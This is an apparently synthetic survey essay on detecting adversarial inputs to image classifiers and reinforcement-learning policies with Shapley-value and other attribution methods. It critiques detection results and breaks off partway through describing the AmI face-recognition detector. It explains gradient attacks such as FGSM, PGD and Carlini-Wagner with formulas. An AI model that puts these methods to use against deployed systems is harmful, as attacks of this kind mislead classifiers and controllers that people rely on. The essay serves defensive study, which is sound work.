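# Detecting adversarial inputs to sequential decision and control policies, and whether feature-attribution detectors carry over from classifiers

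## Adversarial inputs, policies and Shapley values

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a model's output wrong or harmful. In the standard examples, from image classification, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy, often with high confidence. One defence is to train networks that resist such inputs. Another is to leave the network unchanged and add a detector, a separate function that classifies each input as attacked or normal.

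Some detectors use feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature or neuron contributed to an output. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) proposed such a detector for image classifiers, on the hypothesis that the contributions behind a label are abnormal when an adversarial input caused it. Neural networks also serve as policies, which map an agent's observations to actions, in tasks such as flying drones and playing video games. Attackers can perturb those observations too, but it is less clear whether attribution detectors are useful for policies. Judging that requires some background on how attacks work, what a policy is, what the scores measure and how to evaluate a detector.

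### How attackers find a perturbation

Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $c$, and a perturbation $\delta$. In the definition that Fidel and colleagues use, $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ determines which changes count as small. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three widely used norms. $L_0$ counts the coordinates that change, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate. For example, in an image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white and shifting every pixel by 0.01 both have size 1 in $L_2$. In $L_\infty$, the first change has size 1 and the second has size 0.01.

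In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model to explain why a shift of 0.01 per pixel can do harm. If the model's weights are $w$, adding $\eta$ to the input changes the output by $w\cdot\eta$. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ increases the output most by moving every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01, the output rises by 10. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel.

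Deep networks, they argue, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, with the gradient of the training loss $J$ in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. In words: find out, for every input coordinate, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and move it that way by the full budget. It costs one backward pass through the network. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon=0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error of a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network of that time misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

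A single large step is crude where the loss surface bends. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, take many short steps instead, and after each one clip the result so that no pixel strays more than $\epsilon$ from the original. Their basic iterative method (BIM) is

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\big)\big\},\qquad x_0=x,$$

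with a step $\alpha$ of one grey level out of 255 in their experiments. They ran both methods on 50,000 images against Inception v3, a large image classifier. FGSM halved its accuracy even at the smallest budget, but more budget then bought little until about 32 grey levels, by which point the perturbation was beginning to wreck the picture itself. BIM found finer perturbations and fooled the network more often for budgets below 48.

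Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ returns the nearest point inside $x+\mathcal S$. Under an $L_\infty$ limit that projection is just clipping, so the practical difference from BIM is that PGD starts from a random point inside the allowed region, and often restarts from many. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much worse inputs than PGD does. It is a conjecture with good experimental support, not a theorem.

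Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a label $t$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\cdot g(x+\delta),\qquad g(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, before conversion to probabilities. The function $g$ falls as the target's score approaches and then exceeds every other score. The constant $\kappa$ sets how large a lead the attacker wants, so a high $\kappa$ makes the network's mistakes more confident, and $c$ sets the trade-off between a small perturbation and a successful attack. The attack is slow, which doesn't matter for a stored photograph but would be a serious obstacle against a drone in flight. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of it, they ran 20 rounds of search for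 $c$, each with 10,000 gradient steps. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded against it every time.

All four methods need the gradient, so they assume a white-box attacker, one who has the network's structure and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, but can still train a substitute network, attack it, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the real network, where they often work too. Transferred attacks lose some strength. An image classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones.

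### Policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward, and the problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with a probability that depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. Most agents get only an observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, rather than the full state. For this reason, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses the partially observable version of this process as its general model. A policy $\pi(a\mid x)$ gives the probability of each action for a given observation or, if it is deterministic, the action itself.

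The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t,\qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1 .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the return is $1+0+0.81\times 2=2.62$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

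A policy that plays the Atari game Pong is a convenient example with discrete actions. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that FGSM works on such policies. The network's input was the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale, or 28,224 numbers in total. Its output was a probability for each of a few joystick actions, which looks much like a classifier's output.

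In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) trained a policy to fly a simulated drone through an obstacle course. The policy takes in a depth image, whose pixels hold distances, and information about the drone's position. Its action is a pair of real numbers, the drone's forward velocity and its yaw rate. Yaw rate is the speed at which the drone turns about its vertical axis, positive for clockwise and negative for anticlockwise. Tasks with real-valued actions like these are called continuous control.

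Discrete and continuous actions also favour different training methods. An agent with a short list of actions can estimate $Q$ for each one and pick the highest. A continuous action such as a yaw rate has too many possible values to list, so a network that outputs the action directly is the more natural choice. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this split as the general pattern in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Hickling and colleagues use such a network, the actor, with a second network, the critic, that estimates $Q$ and guides the actor's training.

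### The Shapley value, worked by hand

Many attribution methods exist, but the detectors at issue here mostly use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which set $S$ of employees turns up that day. Employee $i$'s share is the average amount by which $i$'s arrival raises the profit, over all groups $i$ could join:

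$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

where $D$ is the whole staff. The fraction looks forbidding, but it only makes the sum equal to an average over all the orders in which people could arrive.

For a model, the employees correspond to input features and the profit to the output. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+3x_2+4x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, and set absent features to 0. Then $v(\varnothing)=0$, $v(\{1\})=2$, $v(\{2\})=3$ and $v(\{1,2\})=9$. The two features can arrive in two orders.

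| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, then 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 2, then 1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 9 |

So $\phi_1=4$ and $\phi_2=5$. The interaction term contributes 4 at this input, and each feature gets half of that in addition to its own contribution, which is 2 for the first feature and 3 for the second.

Averaging loses information about interactions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the example of a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, each symptom gets $\tfrac12(5-0)+\tfrac12(2-5)=1$. A score that added one point per symptom would give the same attributions for this patient.

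Lundberg and Lee's paper introduced SHAP values, which are Shapley values applied to a model's output in this way. Among their properties the most useful here is efficiency, which the paper calls local accuracy. The attributions sum to the output minus the average output over a background set, the sample of ordinary inputs that stands for "feature absent":

$$\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}f(b).$$

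If a drone's policy commands a yaw rate of 0.3 and its average yaw command over the background set $B$ is 0.1, the attributions for yaw sum to 0.2, whatever the depth image contains. For a fixed background set, the total therefore adds no information beyond the command. Any extra information for a detector must come from how the total is divided among the features.

### Background sets and DeepSHAP

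Replacing an absent feature by 0 is arbitrary. The usual practice is to take its value from a background sample, compute the attributions against that sample, and average over the whole set. The answer depends on the set. Suppose that in the worked example the background set holds $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Against $(0,0)$ the attributions are 4 and 5, as before. Against $(1,1)$ both are 0, because the input does not differ from it. The averages are 2 and 2.5, half the earlier figures, although neither the function nor the input has changed. (Efficiency holds: the output is 9, the background average is 4.5, and the attributions sum to 4.5.)

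Averaging the background samples first and comparing once, against $(0.5,0.5)$, gives the wrong attributions, 2.5 and 3. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) make this point for non-linear models in general in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They also show that when an all-black image was the only background sample, an image classifier's black pixels received almost no attribution, even where they plainly mattered. Using 1,000 random training images instead removed the bias. In a model of mortality risk, a 74-year-old man's sex received substantial attribution against a background of the general population and none against a background of older men. Both results are correct because they compare him with different groups.

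Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the model's expected output given the features that are present, which requires knowing how features depend on each other. This dependence is hard to estimate, so most software draws the absent features from the background set without regard to the present ones. With depth images, this patches part of one scene into another, so the attributions depend partly on how the network responds to images no camera would produce. In their survey, Chen and colleagues defend the practice as a description of the function the model computes, but grant that the inputs are unrealistic.

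Then there is the cost. The formula runs over every subset of features, and for the Pong input that means $2^{28{,}224}$ of them. DeepSHAP, the approximation most relevant to neural networks, gets by with something close to an ordinary backward pass:

1. Run the input and one background sample through the network, and record for every neuron the difference between the two runs.
2. Give each non-linear unit a multiplier, the difference in its output divided by the difference in its input. The multipliers of a linear layer are its weights.
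3. Work backwards from the output by the chain rule, multiplying along each path and adding up the paths that reach the same feature.
4. Multiply the result by that feature's own difference. This is its attribution against the one sample.
5. Repeat for every background sample and average.

Treating the samples one at a time is valid because SHAP values can be rewritten as an average over single-sample attributions, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) also notes. The attributions still add up to the output difference, but they are not exact Shapley values. The survey classes DeepSHAP as biased but free of variance, meaning that the same input and background set always give the same scores, which can be systematically wrong. A detector may still work with biased scores, since it needs scores that differ between attacked and normal inputs more than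 it needs correct ones.

DeepSHAP can also stop at a hidden layer and score the neurons there. Either way, it produces one set of scores per output, so each input has ten sets for a ten-label classifier and two for the drone, one for velocity and one for yaw. Together, these sets form the input's attribution signature, which the detector receives.

### Grading a detector

Suppose a test contains 1,000 inputs, 100 of them attacked, with these results.

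| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Normal | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all inputs it classifies correctly, here 94.5%. This overstates how well the detector works, since one that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same test. Accuracy depends on the proportion of inputs that are attacked, and so does the share of flags that are correct. In the table, two-thirds of flags are correct, but if only 1% of inputs were attacked, the same true and false positive rates would produce more than five false flags for every correct one.

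Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use in operation, so it helps to also report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. Fidel and colleagues report both, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%. For a controller that acts 20 times a second, a 5% rate means one false flag per second on average.

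The first attribution detectors judged one photograph and one label at a time, and the classifier's answer had no effect on the next photograph. A policy acts hundreds of times in an episode, and its actions change what it observes next. If a perturbed depth image turns the drone towards a wall, the following images show the wall and may look abnormal even if they are not perturbed. The action may also be a real number, so an attack has no correct label to flip. The question is whether an abnormal pattern of contributions still indicates an attack under these conditions, and whether anyone has shown that it does.

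## How attribution-based detectors work in classifiers

The case for attribution detectors is an argument with four premises:

1. A small perturbation mostly changes features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb.
2. The network's wrong label then rests on an unusual mix of features. The disturbed ones point to the wrong class, and the undisturbed ones still point to the right class.
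3. Attributions measure how much each feature contributed, so they reveal the mix.
4. The attribution signatures of normal inputs cluster by class, so a mix of two classes stands out.

Fidel and colleagues take the first premise from Ilyas and colleagues, who divide predictive features into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature of a car, such as its wheels, survives any small change to the image. A non-robust feature is a faint pattern that people don't notice but that helps a network predict the label. Suppose a certain set of pixels is 0.005 brighter than average in photographs of cars and 0.005 darker than average in photographs of cats. Over thousands of pixels, that pattern could separate the two classes well. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.01 can turn the car's pattern into the cat's, but the wheels remain visible. If networks trained on the same data learn the same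 faint patterns, this would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

A detector can work even if this argument is wrong. In the experiments below, attacked images differ from normal ones in several ways besides the kind of feature that changed, and any of these could alter the attributions. The classifier mislabels the attacked images, many lie close to the boundary between two labels, and all contain added noise. To support the argument, an experiment would have to rule out these other explanations, for instance by showing that the detector does not flag unperturbed images that the classifier mislabels, or images with random noise of the same size.

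### SHAP signatures from the last hidden layer

Fidel and colleagues built detectors for two classifiers. The first was ResNet-56, a 56-layer network with 93.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The second was a small network with 99.25% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a normal image, an attack method, a norm, the attack's settings and a wrong target label, all at random, and run the attack. Keep the result only if the classifier gives it the target label.
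2. Repeat this to build a large collection. For CIFAR-10, the training set held 10,134 attacked and 19,463 normal images, and the test set 7,995 and 9,339.
3. Use DeepSHAP to score every neuron in the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, for each of the ten labels. ResNet-56 has 64 neurons there, so its signature is 640 numbers. The MNIST network has 128, which gives 1,280.
4. Train a second network to separate attacked from normal signatures. It has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 16 units, and its output is a single number between 0 and 1.

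They chose the penultimate layer because its neurons represent high-level features of the image, whereas a single pixel means little by itself.

Fidel and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis by drawing each signature as a grid with a row for every neuron and a column for every label. A normal car has five distinctive rows, with strong positive values for "automobile" and "truck". Normal cats share a group of positive values in the upper middle of the grid. After a PGD attack made the classifier label the car a cat, two of the car's five rows remained, and part of the cats' group had appeared. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the two remaining rows are robust car features and the three lost ones are non-robust, but they call this speculation. This explanation is also circular, because the only evidence that a row is robust is that it remained after this attack. A better test would measure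 each neuron's sensitivity before the attack and then check whether the attack changed the sensitive ones.

They also project the signatures onto a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. The normal CIFAR-10 images form ten clusters, one for each class, and the adversarial images form an eleventh. The ten clusters are expected because a classifier can only be accurate if its last hidden layer separates the classes. The eleventh is harder to reconcile with the fourth premise. A car disguised as a cat and a ship disguised as a frog are different mixes, so one might expect them to lie in different places. Their shared cluster suggests that attacked images have something in common besides the classes involved, but this is not strong evidence because UMAP distorts distances.

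The detectors performed well when the same attacks appeared in training and testing, with an AUC of 0.966 for CIFAR-10 and 0.967 for MNIST. To simulate an unknown attack, Fidel and colleagues left out one combination of attack method and norm at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one. The AUC stayed about the same, at 0.965 for CIFAR-10 and 0.973 for MNIST. At a false positive rate of 5%, they describe the true positive rate as high for "most attacks", which implies that the detector missed some attacks more often. They left attacks that adapt to the detector for future work, and the next section covers these.

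They interpret the results on held-out attacks as a sign that the signatures capture an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. But the held-out attacks were fairly similar to the ones used in training. BIM and PGD, for example, are nearly the same procedure, so when one is held out, the other is still in the training set.

Fidel and colleagues also seem to have removed misclassified images from the normal images in their CIFAR-10 test. A classifier with 93.39% accuracy gets 9,339 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images right, which is exactly the number of normal images used to test the detector. If they did remove the errors, the classifier labelled every normal image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly. A detector that recognised classification errors, and had no information about attacks, could then have scored an AUC of 1.

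### What SHAP adds to the activations

The third premise gives SHAP a specific job, which is to reveal the mix of features behind a label. In the penultimate layer that job is small. Let $h_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, $\bar h_j$ its average over the background set, and $W_{cj}$ the weight from neuron $j$ to label $c$. Only one linear layer separates these neurons from the raw scores for the labels, so the SHAP value of neuron $j$ for the raw score of label $c$ is exactly

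$$\phi_{cj}=W_{cj}\,(h_j-\bar h_j).$$

If a neuron's activation is 2 above its average, and its weights are 0.5 for "cat" and −0.3 for "automobile", it contributes 1.0 to the cat score and −0.6 to the automobile score. The weights and averages are the same for every image, so each of the 640 numbers is one of the 64 activations minus a constant, multiplied by another constant. If SHAP explains the probabilities instead of the raw scores, the formula is more complicated, but the signature still depends only on those 64 activations.

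The SHAP step may still help in practice by putting the information in a form that a small network can learn from more easily. Training the same detector on the 64 activations alone would test this, but Fidel and colleagues report no such experiment. The closest comparison in their paper is a published result for an earlier detector that used activations from internal layers. Its accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, and it scored much lower on unfamiliar attacks. That detector worked under different conditions, so the comparison is loose. The results show that attacked images have unusual activations in the last hidden layer, but not that the SHAP step made the detector work.

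### Leave-one-out attributions and their spread

Another detector from the same year uses a simpler attribution and explains its success differently. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, erase one input feature at a time by setting it to 0, and record how much the probability of the predicted label falls. If $c$ is the predicted label and $x_{(i)}$ is the input without feature $i$, the leave-one-out attribution is

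$$\phi(x)_i=f(x)_c-f(x_{(i)})_c .$$

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so scoring all of them takes 3,073 runs of the network. Yang and colleagues found that these attributions are more spread out for attacked images than for normal ones. They measure the spread by the interquartile range,

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi(x))=Q_{0.75}(\phi(x))-Q_{0.25}(\phi(x)),$$

where $Q_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the attributions lies. If the middle half of an image's attributions runs from −0.001 to 0.001, its IQR is 0.002. The simplest version of the detector flags any image whose IQR exceeds a threshold.

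Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region near the boundary between labels. This would spread out the attributions, because the predicted probability is more sensitive to changes in the raw score there. In a classifier with two labels, the probability of the predicted one is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its lead in raw score. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. If erasing a pixel lowers $z$ by 0.1, the probability falls by about 0.025 when $p=0.5$, but by only about 0.001 when $p=0.99$. The same effects on the raw score therefore produce attributions about 25 times as spread out at the boundary, whether or not the pixels' features are robust. A normal image near the boundary would have widely spread attributions too.

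This also explains why the simple detector is weak against the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) with a high $\kappa$, which makes the classifier confident in the wrong label and so shrinks the spread. Yang and colleagues argue that neurons in the middle layers should still show signs of uncertainty, because an attacked image drifts away from the original gradually, layer by layer. For a neuron $n$ with activation $f_n(x)$, the attribution is $f_n(x)-f_n(x_{(i)})$, which can be computed for every neuron from the same 3,073 runs. The full detector, ML-LOO, computes the spread for many neurons and combines these spreads by logistic regression, which learns a weight for each neuron from examples of attacked and normal images.

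When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 was 0.995 for C&W, 0.999 for PGD and 0.997 for FGSM. On a 121-layer network for CIFAR-100, its AUC for C&W was still 0.958, but it caught only 7% of those attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 66% at a rate of 5%. A detector with a high AUC can therefore be nearly useless at the false positive rates a user would accept.

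The test on unfamiliar attacks was also harder than Fidel and colleagues' version, since the detector trained on C&W alone. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet the results were:

| Attack in the test | AUC | True positive rate at 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack | 0.994 | 97% |
| DeepFool | 0.992 | 96% |
| JSMA | 0.984 | 91% |
| PGD | 0.879 | 48% |
| FGSM | 0.796 | 14% |

Like C&W, DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and JSMA look for a perturbation just large enough to change the label. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary, the Boundary Attack needs only the classifier's decisions, and JSMA tries to change few pixels. PGD and FGSM instead use a fixed perturbation budget, which can carry an image well past the boundary. The pattern fits the idea that ML-LOO detects where an attack tends to stop. It doesn't fit the idea that all adversarial examples share a single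 trace, because a detector trained on FGSM caught 99% of the FGSM images, most of which this detector missed.

Varying the confidence of the attack had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues trained their detector, ML-LOO, on C&W images with values of $\kappa$ between 1 and 29. Its AUC was 0.988 on images with $\kappa=50$, 0.840 on new images with the same mix of $\kappa$ values as in training, and 0.711 on images with $\kappa=0$. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 94%, 42% and 21% of these images, respectively. The other three detectors in the comparison did worse in all three cases, so ML-LOO was an advance for its time. Still, it missed most of the $\kappa=0$ images, even though it had been trained on the same attack at higher confidence settings.

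The normal images raise the same difficulty as before. Yang and colleagues report that they attacked only images the classifier had labelled correctly and used the unperturbed originals as the normal set, so their tests also contained no unperturbed images that the classifier had mislabelled.

### SHAP values of pixels

The highest accuracies come from a two-page experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Saito and Wang (2019), in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, computed attributions for the pixels themselves, using Inception v3 as the classifier. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in $m$ small steps from a background image $b$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

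$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i(z_k),\qquad z_k=b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b),$$

where $z_k$ is the image after $k$ steps and $g_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to pixel $i$.

They applied it within the SHAP framework to 10,000 pairs of images, each a clean photograph and its attacked copy, and kept a fifth of the pairs for testing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, correctly identified 99.81% of images as clean or attacked when the attack aimed for any wrong label, 99.83% when it aimed for a random label, and 99.87% when it aimed for the classifier's second choice. Logistic regression reached about 99%.

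These figures are little evidence about other attacks, because all three attacks were versions of BIM at a single strength, and Saito and Wang report no test in which the attack differed from the one used in training. A linear method nearly solves the task, which suggests that BIM left an obvious pattern in the pixel attributions. The pattern could come from the texture of BIM's noise as easily as from an unusual mix of features.

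Saito and Wang have another explanation. They found that the absolute SHAP values were larger for clean images than for attacked ones, and suggest that the network cannot provide enough "evidence" for a decision about an attacked image. This is hard to accept because of efficiency. In their main example, the classifier labelled a photograph "African elephant" with 99.00% confidence and its attacked copy "ping-pong ball" with 99.21%. If the attributions explain probabilities, efficiency requires each image's attributions to sum to its confidence minus a background average, and that average is close to zero when there are a thousand classes. The two totals are therefore almost the same. If the absolute values are smaller but the total is the same, the positive and negative contributions cancel less, and it isn't obvious why that would be weaker evidence.

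The finding also seems to conflict with ML-LOO, where attributions were more widely spread for attacked images. The two results could both be right, because the networks, attacks and attribution methods all differ. If so, there is no general rule that attacks make attributions larger or smaller, and a detector that relies on either effect has to be checked again for every new combination.

### Detectors that train only on normal inputs

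All the detectors so far need examples of attacks for training. Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, avoid this with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, and it usually does badly on inputs unlike those in its training data. They train one for each label, on the explanations of normal images that the classifier gives that label. When a new image arrives, the detector works as follows:

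1. Find the classifier's label $c'$ for the image $x'$.
2. Compute the explanation $\phi'$, which here is the gradient of the score for $c'$ with respect to each pixel.
3. Reconstruct $\phi'$ with the autoencoder for $c'$.
4. Flag the image if the reconstruction error exceeds the threshold for that label.

This applies the fourth premise directly, since the detector checks whether an image labelled "3" has the sort of explanation that 3s normally have. It also tests unfamiliar attacks more fairly, because every attack is unfamiliar to the detector. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the AUC averaged over the ten labels was 0.9583 for FGSM, 0.9942 for PGD and 0.9944 for MIM, a relative of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next. Halving the budget made the attacks harder to detect, but the average AUC stayed above 0.95 for all three.

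Ko and Lim's experiment shows that standard attacks make explanations abnormal for the predicted label, at least in a digit classifier with one convolutional layer. It has no bearing on SHAP, because they used plain gradients. It also leaves open whether fragile features are the cause, because they counted only attacks that changed the label. If an attack makes the classifier label an 8 as a 3, the image still shows an 8, and its gradient might look abnormal for a 3 for that reason alone.

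*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) presents a detector based on this kind of mismatch. Its classifier compares parts of an image with a list of prototypes, each with a picture showing what it represents. If an attack makes the classifier call a car a cat, the most active prototype should be a cat, and its picture will look nothing like the car in the image. A second network compares the picture with the image and flags the image if the two seem to belong to different classes. The reasoning is close to the fourth premise but doesn't use the first, so a sensible explanation-based detector doesn't require a theory of robust and non-robust features.

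### Tests from 2025

The results from 2019 to 2021 no longer indicate current performance, because they concern small images and the networks and attacks of that period. Work from 2025 applies attribution-based detection to newer image models, radio signals and network traffic. The reported scores are as high as before or higher, but the models, data and attributions differ too much for the scores to show a trend. The next section discusses AmI, an older detector for face recognition that Ma and Ye (2025) retested in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*.

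Many researchers working with images have moved from networks like ResNet to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention weights to decide how much each patch influences the others. *Protego* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to detect attacks, because attention falls on different regions in attacked and normal images. It reports an AUC above 0.95 for each of six common attacks on three pre-trained transformers. Attention weights are part of the network's ordinary computation, not SHAP values, so *Protego* is better evidence for the broad idea that attacks disturb how a network uses its input than for SHAP signatures in particular.

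*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses Shapley values in a defence, rather than a detector, for networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. As the strength of a PGD attack rose from 0 to 0.025 and then 0.1, the Shapley values of the signal's 128 data points fell, and more of them became negative. If these values explain the score of the correct label, the fall is weak evidence for the hypothesis because it is close to a mathematical necessity. The attack lowers that score, so by the efficiency property the Shapley values must have a lower sum. The paper notes that direct SHAP analysis is impractical on real data because the label of a received signal is uncertain under attack.

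The most detailed of these tests concerns intrusion detection, where a classifier labels network traffic as benign or malicious and an attacker tries to disguise malicious traffic as benign. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, used recordings from 105 internet-connected devices, with 39 features per sample, such as packet counts and protocol indicators. Like Ko and Lim, they trained an autoencoder on normal explanations only, but their explanations were SHAP values of the input features. The detector flags a sample if the squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.02, the 99th percentile of errors on clean validation data.

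The detector flagged 45 of 10,000 clean samples. Out of 10,000 attacked samples for each method, it missed 52 from FGSM, none from PGD and 96 from DeepFool, with AUCs between 0.9986 and 0.9993. But its false positive rate of 0.45% would mean 4,500 false alarms per million clean samples. The comparison model raised 265 false alarms and missed between 790 and 3,351 attacks. The size of the improvement means little, however, because Sharma and colleagues say in one place that the comparison model trained on FGSM examples and in another that both models trained only on clean data.

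In their analysis of individual features, the time between packets rose from 33rd to 2nd place in importance under FGSM and to 4th under PGD, which suggests that the attacks drastically changed how the classifier used its input. But the SHAP values listed for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features. Such different attacks should not produce the same values, so at least one column is probably wrong.

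Even if the detection rates are right, they may only reflect the labels the classifier assigned. By the paper's definition, the signatures come only from malicious traffic, and it is unclear whether the clean test samples included any benign traffic. If they did not, the classifier would have labelled most clean samples malicious and the successfully disguised ones benign. The sum of the SHAP values follows the classifier's output, so the signatures of the two groups would differ even if the attack had left no other trace. A detector could then score well by flagging whatever the classifier labelled benign, which would make it useless on a network where most traffic is benign. Adding unperturbed benign samples to the test would show whether the detector does this.

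The perturbed samples may also be unrealistic, because the attack was limited only in the size of the perturbation and did not have to produce a combination of packet counts, timings and protocols that could occur in real traffic. An autoencoder trained directly on the 39 features might detect impossible combinations without attributions, but the comparison does not clearly include such an autoencoder.

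## Attackers who know the detector

The detection rates so far come from standard attacks, which are designed to fool only the classifier, while an adaptive attack is designed to fool the detector as well. An attribution detector can withstand an adaptive attack only if every perturbation that changes the output also disturbs the attributions. If an attacker can get the wrong output while keeping the attributions normal, a high detection rate shows only that the standard attacks weren't designed to do this.

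### AmI and face recognition

The longest dispute over this premise concerns AmI, a detector that Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. It protects a face-recognition network, which names the person in a photograph. Tao and colleagues assume that a correct identification rests on attributes a person could point to, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. A small perturbation leaves all of these looking the same, so they argue that the wrong name must rest on something else. AmI does not use SHAP values, but it shares the idea that wrong outputs have abnormal reasons. It works as follows:

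1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses. In each layer, keep the neurons whose activations change by more than the layer's median change.
2. Paste the original nose into other people's photographs, and keep the neurons whose activations hardly change. This removes neurons that respond to much else besides the nose.
3. Call the neurons that pass both tests the nose's "witnesses". Find them using ten photographs, and do the same for the other attributes.
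4. Make a second copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons.
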